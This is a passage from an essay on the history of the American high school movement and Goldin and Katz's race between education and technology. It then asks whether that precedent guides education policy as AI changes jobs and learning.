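The estimated effect of the laws could be too high if states passed them when enrollment was already rising for other reasons. It could be too low if enforcement improved everywhere at once, because that improvement would appear as part of the national trend. Clay and colleagues find that attendance laws passed after 1880 had significant effects on enrollment and attendance. Their finding is compatible with the estimate because the laws mainly kept younger children in school.

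### What happened when a town opened a high school

In *High Schools and the Uneven Rise in American Opportunity*, Doxey, Karger and Nencka (2026) compiled a record of American high schools and when they opened, then used linked census records to follow children into their twenties and thirties. Their evidence is much more detailed than comparisons between states, which can't show what a high school did for the children who lived near it.

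The number of towns and cities with a high school grew from about 730 in 1850 to nearly 9,700 in 1900, before most of the rise in enrollment. The first wave of building therefore can't have been a response to the free tuition laws of the 1910s, and much of it came before the growth in office work after 1900. In many places, the high school movement after 1910 meant filling and enlarging existing schools.

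Doxey and her colleagues compared children in towns that opened a high school with children who lived more than three miles from any town that had one. They used openings before 1909, with a median date of 1885. Towns that built high schools were larger and had better-paid workers, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore also compared people by their age when the school opened, since a ten-year-old could benefit from it but a 25-year-old could not. Attendance did not diverge among people who were too old to use the new school, though it would have if the towns with high schools had simply been pulling ahead.

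Two decades after a high school opened, school attendance at ages 17 and 18 had risen by about 10 percentage points relative to the comparison towns. Attendance at ages 11 to 14 did not change, which suggests that the towns weren't improving all their schools at the same time. The results were similar in comparisons between towns that built early and towns that built later, and among children whose families had not moved. Some other change could still have affected the same age groups in the same towns, but it would have had to coincide with openings spread over several decades.

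A local high school also made young people more likely to leave. In their twenties, those who had grown up near one were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to live at least 50 miles from their childhood home, and the difference was larger in their thirties. This is a problem for the idea of an intergenerational loan, because a town could not collect school taxes from graduates who had moved away. Goldin and Katz recognized that many educated young people left the Great Plains. The loan could still work nationally if most towns educated their children and received graduates from elsewhere, but it would then depend on much more than ties within one community.

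### Gains by sex, class and race

Boys and girls both attended school more after a high school opened, but only women became more likely to have paid work. Labor force participation rose by 4.9 percentage points among women aged 20 to 28, and many became clerks or teachers. They also married and had children later. The effect on work was smaller by their thirties, when more had married and many employers refused to hire or keep married women. Among men in their twenties, participation fell slightly, apparently because more went to college. Men also moved into clerical and professional jobs.

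Doxey and colleagues conclude that access to high school explains about a third of the rise in young women's labor force participation between 1870 and 1930, from 20 to 37 percent. They begin with the 4.9-point effect and multiply it by the growth in access, from about 15 percent of the white population outside large cities to about 70 percent:

0.049 × 0.55 / 0.17 = 0.159

This explains only 16 percent of the rise. To reach a third, they assume that the effect on work grew in proportion to the effect on attendance, which replaces 0.049 with 0.094 and gives 30 percent. The assumption is plausible because schools expanded after they opened, but the larger figure is less secure. It also can't be added to Vidart's estimate that electrification caused a quarter of the rise in women's participation, because some women may have needed both a high school education and the jobs that electricity made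 more productive.

Children from richer families gained the most. Attendance rose by 7 to 8 percentage points among boys whose fathers had higher-paying occupations and by about 3 points among boys whose fathers had lower-paying ones. The pattern was similar for girls. Judging by the family formula, this was probably because a free school removed tuition, but a poor family still lost the teenager's wages.

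Doxey and her colleagues found no average effect on Black children's attendance and no clear effect on their work in adulthood. Most Black families lived in the segregated South, where very few communities provided a high school for Black pupils. Many Black children also had no good elementary school. The researchers had too little data to measure what the few Black high schools achieved, so their result reflects how rarely Black children had access to a high school rather than how much they would have gained from one. The gap between Black and white children widened as white attendance rose.

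Iowa records from the state's three large cities in 1914 show that teenagers from more educated families were much more likely to attend high school, but most students came from homes whose head had not finished it. Among teenagers aged 15 to 18, 64 percent of those from graduates' homes were in high school or college, compared with 27 percent of the others. Yet 80 percent of high school students came from non-graduates' homes, because so few adults had graduated. The figures imply that only about one teenager in ten lived in a graduate's home. Parents who had not finished high school could outvote the educated minority, which helps explain how the schools won public funding.

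The class gap that Doxey and her colleagues measured comes mainly from schools that opened before the mass enrollment of 1910 to 1940, so it may not hold for that period. By 1940, 71 percent of fourteen- to seventeen-year-olds were enrolled. Even if that included everyone of that age from the richer half of families, at least 42 percent of those from the poorer half must have been enrolled too.

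## What Goldin and Katz conclude for college, training and artificial intelligence

Goldin and Katz conclude from the high school movement that when technology raises the demand for skill, the gains spread widely only if most people can get the next level of schooling. Many families can't pay for that schooling themselves. In 1910 the next level was high school. Since about 1980 it has been college or substantial job training, which Goldin and Katz think the country never made accessible in the same way.

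### The features they credit

In their 2008 book, Goldin and Katz attribute the early spread of American schooling to what they call its "virtues." In *The Education Factor*, a review of the book, Gross lists these virtues as public funding, local control, the separation of church and state, a lack of bias between girls and boys, and an open and forgiving structure. The structure was forgiving in that a pupil who did poorly at eleven, for example, could still enter high school.

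Goldin and Katz (2003) found in *The "Virtues" of the Past* that almost all of these features existed before the Civil War. The features help explain why American towns could respond when employers began to want educated workers, but not why high schools filled up after 1910.

Goldin judged in 2001 that most of the virtues still helped, but several had developed drawbacks. Forgiving schools brought in teenagers who might otherwise have stayed away, but once nearly everyone enrolls, the same leniency can mean weak standards and little effort. Small districts that relied on property taxes built schools quickly but produced large differences in spending. Some state laws meant to equalize school spending reduced average spending, even in poorer districts. A general academic education keeps a pupil's options open, but it can leave the weakest pupils with little to offer an employer.

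The states that led in 1928 mostly still had better schools 65 years later. Goldin reports a correlation of 0.60 between states' graduation rates in 1928 and an index of test scores and dropout rates around 1993. Without California, North Dakota and Nevada, the correlation is 0.77. It doesn't show which of the virtues that Goldin and Katz see in American schooling preserved the early advantage. The remedies in their 2008 book, which range from better preschools to more financial aid for college students, rely much more on public funding and open access than on local control.

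### College after 1980

In a December 2023 profile by the International Monetary Fund, Katz said the United States has an "incomplete postsecondary education revolution." He thinks the country could have provided college and vocational education as it had provided high school, but left that to families. He wants more investment in state universities, vocational education and sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs in a particular industry.

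Schooling did grow much more slowly after mid-century. Katz finds that the average years of school Americans had completed by age 30 rose from 7.3 to 13.2 between the cohorts born in 1876 and 1951, or nearly 0.8 years per decade. The average rose by only 1.13 years between the cohorts born in 1951 and 1993, or 0.27 per decade.

Some slowdown in the growth of schooling was probably unavoidable. At the earlier pace, the cohort born in 1993 would have averaged about 16.5 years of school, slightly more than a four-year college degree takes. The actual average was 14.4.

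The college wage premium rose as growth in the supply of graduates slowed. In *The Future of Inequality*, Goldin and Katz (2009) calculate that the supply of college-educated workers relative to others grew by 3.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1980, but by only 2.0 percent a year from 1980 to 2005. The premium rose by 23 percentage points in the second period.

The race model implies that the slowdown in schooling mattered, but its rough estimate of how much depends on which earlier period one treats as normal. If relative supply had kept growing at 3.8 percent a year for those 25 years, it would have ended about 45 log points higher. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the premium would then have been about 22 log points lower, nearly cancelling its rise. But the 1960s and 1970s were unusual because the baby boom generation was reaching college age. Relative supply grew by 3.0 percent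 a year from 1915 to 1960, and at that rate the premium would have been only 12 or 13 log points lower.

Goldin and Katz find that immigration and the decline of unions played smaller roles. The decline of unions accounts for about 3 points of the 23-point rise in the premium. Without immigration, the premium would still have risen by about 20 points, because most of the slowdown in college attainment occurred among people born in the United States.

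It is puzzling that more young people didn't finish college if it paid so well. Goldin and Katz blame rising tuition and high schools that left graduates unprepared for college courses. Gross doubts that money can solve the problem and suspects deeper social and cultural causes. The formula for a family's choice provides a partial explanation, since high tuition, lost wages and difficulty borrowing can outweigh even a large gain in later pay. It doesn't explain why some students enroll with enough money and still drop out.

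Kling and Merrifield (2009), in *Goldin and Katz and Education Policy Failings in Historical Perspective*, object that attending school is different from acquiring useful skills. In later work, Katz partly accepts this. He notes that after 1980 college enrollment grew mostly at community colleges, for-profit colleges and less selective public institutions with less money. His studies showed that employers put little value on degrees from expensive for-profit colleges.

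At a 2025 symposium for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Katz described this as expansion "on the cheap." According to the transcript in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*, he said that top universities had added hardly any places in 30 or 40 years, while less selective colleges had "flooded the market." Pay was falling for the lowest-paid college graduates, but students who barely got into a state research university still gained a great deal. The lesson from the high school movement therefore depends on quality as well as access. In Iowa in 1915, too, a year of high school raised earnings much more than an extra year of rural elementary school.

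Katz considers Canada a good comparison because its employers adopted similar technology. Canada kept expanding access to college, and inequality grew less there than in the United States. Canada also kept a larger share of its workers in unions, so education may not explain the whole difference. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, pointed to the possible drawback that fewer Canadians earn advanced degrees, perhaps because the lower premium makes them less worthwhile.

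Katz recommends vocational and sectoral training for people who have already finished high school. It would add a specific skill to their general education, whereas a European apprentice in 1910 often had only the specific skill. His support for this training therefore need not conflict with the case for general schooling, even though narrow skills lose their value when technology changes.

### Where the race model falls short

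In his prepared Jackson Hole remarks, Katz reported that the race between education and technology explains much less of the recent rise in wage inequality than of the earlier rise. Rising returns to education account for 75 percent of the increase from 1980 to 2000, but only 33 percent of the increase from 2000 to 2023. The race model also predicts a higher college premium in the 2020s than workers received. The premium stopped growing around 2015, although the supply of graduates was still growing only slowly.

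The model in the 2008 book assumes that demand for college graduates grows at a fairly steady rate, so a prediction that is too high suggests demand has slowed. In his slides, Katz lists remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible reasons for the gap since the pandemic. He also notes that demand for analytical skills slowed in the 2000s, while jobs that combined them with social skills did better. Much of the remaining rise in inequality has been among college graduates, including very high pay at the top. Sending more people to college would do less to reduce this inequality than it did to reduce the gap between graduates and everyone else.

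*What Does Human Capital Do?*, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor's 2012 review of the book, had already identified a weakness in the model. With only two groups of workers, the model can't describe how jobs grew for both professionals and low-paid service workers while computers replaced bookkeepers and machine operators in the middle of the pay scale. Simple versions also imply that better technology raises everyone's pay, although the real wages of less educated men fell for long periods. Acemoglu and Autor proposed modeling the tasks that workers and machines perform, so that a technology can take tasks away from one group.

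Katz himself now uses tasks in this way. He can reply that two groups work well for a long history in which the main change was how many people finished high school or college, and that his version of the model lets technology move tasks between groups. But two groups are too few for choosing among today's policies, because a community college certificate and a degree from a leading university would both count as "college."

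The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* rejects the emphasis on technology altogether and blames slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers' bargaining power. Katz includes weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage among the causes of inequality, but attributes 50 to 60 percent of the rise since 1980 to education not keeping up with the demand for skills. The disagreement is narrower for the years since 2000, when he estimates that education explains only a third of the rise.

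### What Katz expects from AI

Katz bases his view of AI on how it differs from older software, for which a programmer had to write out every step of a task. Computers therefore took over routine work such as filing and bookkeeping, while people kept the work that depended on judgment they couldn't put into rules. AI systems learn from examples, so they can also write emails, analyze data and prepare presentations.

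Katz leaves open which kinds of expertise AI will make more or less valuable. He doesn't assume that it will favor educated workers just because computers did. In his account, factories made artisans' skills less valuable but created demand for "mass expertise," which high schools could supply. Computers then made routine office skills less valuable and the "elite expertise" of college graduates more valuable.

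In 2023 he said that AI might make doctors, lawyers and other highly paid professionals more productive, which would increase inequality. He said it might instead make their expertise cheap and widely available, which would help middle-skill workers do jobs that now require a professional.

In the second possibility, technology would lower the relative demand for college graduates instead of raising it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI reduces this demand by 10 log points over a decade while the relative supply of graduates grows by 20. With an elasticity of 2, the college wage premium changes by (−10 − 20)/2 = −15 log points. Two-thirds of that fall comes from additional schooling and one-third from technology. The lower premium would reduce inequality between the two groups, but it would also reduce the reward for going to college.

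Cheaper expertise wouldn't help every worker in the affected jobs. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the effect depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If tax software handles only simple returns, tax preparers spend their time on difficult ones, so fewer people qualify for the job and those who do can earn more. If the software handles the difficult returns, more people can do the remaining work, and pay tends to fall. A policy that opens an occupation to people with less schooling can therefore hurt those who trained for years to enter it.

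The early studies that Katz reviewed in August 2025 gave some evidence for the more equal outcome. AI increased productivity in writing, customer support and software development, with larger gains for novices and less skilled workers. A Danish study found little effect on pay or hours. But the productivity experiments mostly measured how well people did existing jobs with AI's help. An employer who can get the same work from a novice may also hire fewer people.

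At Jackson Hole, the economist Chad Jones raised a more pessimistic case with Katz. When tractors replaced farmworkers, factories could hire them. Jones asked where displaced workers would find jobs if AI could do most mental work and robots kept improving. Katz answered that very productive AI would create new industries, and that he worried more about "so-so automation," a term from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo for machines just good enough to replace workers but that add little to output. He gave the example of driverless long-haul trucks, which would eliminate jobs but might increase trade enough to create work for local drivers.

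That example depends on local driving remaining harder to automate, and Jones had just pointed out that driverless taxis were already operating in San Francisco. New industries help workers only if people do some of the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Katz said the net effect was still open.

### Whether the precedent applies to AI

Tim Knowles, who leads the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, thinks the high school movement shows what to do now. In *AI is about to disrupt millions of jobs*, Knowles (2026) calls for states to redesign high school and praises an Alabama plan to assess every student's readiness for work as well as college. He says that states responded to the loss of farm jobs by passing compulsory schooling laws, and that the country then added an average of one high school a day for 30 years.

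Goldin and Katz would disagree with the first part of this history, since they estimate that the laws explain only 6 or 7 percent of the rise in enrollment. The figure of one school a day for 30 years comes to about 11,000 schools, but nearly 9,700 towns and cities already had a high school by 1900. A state could simply require more education today if laws had raised enrollment, but if free places and better jobs raised it, the state would have to pay for the places and hope that employers still wanted the graduates.

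High school is also no longer the next level of schooling for most Americans, so the closest equivalent to the old movement would be free or cheap college and training. Knowles's proposal is still compatible with Goldin and Katz's view, because they consider poor preparation in high school one of the main obstacles to finishing college. He wants schools to teach general skills, such as communication and critical thinking.

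Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted policies that can adapt, because AI will affect some workers much more than others. But Goldin's comparison of school with apprenticeship suggests that broad education has an advantage over targeted policies when nobody knows which jobs will change, because it doesn't require officials to guess correctly. This works only if AI leaves enough well-paid jobs that use a broad education.

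Matt Barnum doubts that we can count on this. In Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (June 2026), he points out that past technologies mostly replaced farm, factory and routine office work, so people could move up by staying in school longer. AI can do research, writing and analysis that once required a graduate. In an experiment he describes, highly educated people did much better than others on a workplace-style problem without AI, but their advantage was much smaller with it.

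Goldin and Katz can answer that their theory does not require technology to favor educated workers. Nineteenth-century factories replaced skilled artisans with less skilled workers, and the race model allows demand for skill to fall. This answer defends the theory, but it means the case for expanding education depends on whether new technology raises demand for what schools teach. If AI reduces the value of what colleges teach, a large public expansion of college could leave many graduates with degrees that employers don't need.

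#### What has happened to graduates' jobs

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In June, Barnum concluded that most data did not show AI destroying the prospects of young college graduates. In September, Boles (2026) reported in *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* that entry-level job postings had fallen by as much as 73 percent in four years, by some counts. But overall unemployment was about 4.1 percent, and 52 percent of executives in one survey expected AI to increase entry-level hiring. Employers can cut postings for many reasons besides AI, and low overall unemployment can hide trouble among young workers.

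Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, gives a more worrying account from his own experience. He once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35, from recent college graduates to established professors. In November he estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of the work it did under him. This is one economist's judgment about an unusual office, and many of his former colleagues disliked the estimate. But the staff had the kind of education that, according to Goldin and Katz's lesson, more people should get.

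Furman also worries about people who learn by doing junior work. A school can teach economics, but new graduates have usually learned to give useful advice by doing the job under supervision. Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* makes the related argument that today's productivity gains rely on people who developed their judgment before AI tools existed. If firms stop hiring beginners, more years of college won't fully replace that experience. Katz's interest in job training fits this problem better than a call for more degrees, provided the training includes real work.

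Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Boles that the effects so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. He expects significant job losses over the coming decades but thinks most of the people affected will find new work. If he is right, neither low unemployment in 2026 nor a few bad years for graduates would show whether the lesson from the high school movement holds.

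#### Whether students still learn

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, raises a different problem. Past generations adapted to new technology by learning new skills. That depended on the technology not disrupting learning itself, but students can now have AI do much of the thinking.

One trial that Fan reviews gave about a thousand high school students access to an AI tutor in mathematics. An ordinary version raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but the students who used it scored 17 percent lower than other students on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent, with no detectable harm on the exam. In another trial, access to AI improved scores on a later test taken without it. Fan concludes that the tool's design seems to matter a great deal, and that nobody has yet shown a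 loss of learning across the whole population.

These results make Kling and Merrifield's objection more serious, because students could complete more years of school while learning less in each. Goldin and Katz can reply that schools still choose how pupils use AI, and that good tutoring could make public education cheaper and better. But governments would then need to measure what students can do without help, because years of schooling, which worked well enough for tracking the high school movement, would be a poor guide.

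Schools could also use AI to teach the wrong skills. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, argues that AI makes skills such as basic programming easier to teach while lowering their value at work. A school that notices only that these skills have become easier to teach will teach more of them. The high schools of the 1910s avoided a similar mistake by teaching mainly general subjects, although they did add typing and bookkeeping.

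#### The difference in speed

AI may also change jobs faster than schools can respond. Knowles contrasts the fall in farm work, from a third of employment to 8 percent over 50 years, with an investor's prediction that AI could eliminate 15 percent of knowledge workers' jobs within three years. A child who started kindergarten in 2026 will finish high school in 2039. Even successful school reform would take decades to change most of the workforce, because each year's graduates are only a small part of it.

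The high school movement was quick partly because so many towns had built schools before 1910. The United States could now expand college enrollment through its large network of state universities and community colleges. Training for adults can work even faster. But a town in 1910 could see which jobs employers were filling with high school graduates before it paid for more school places, while AI may change the jobs open to graduates again before a new class finishes.
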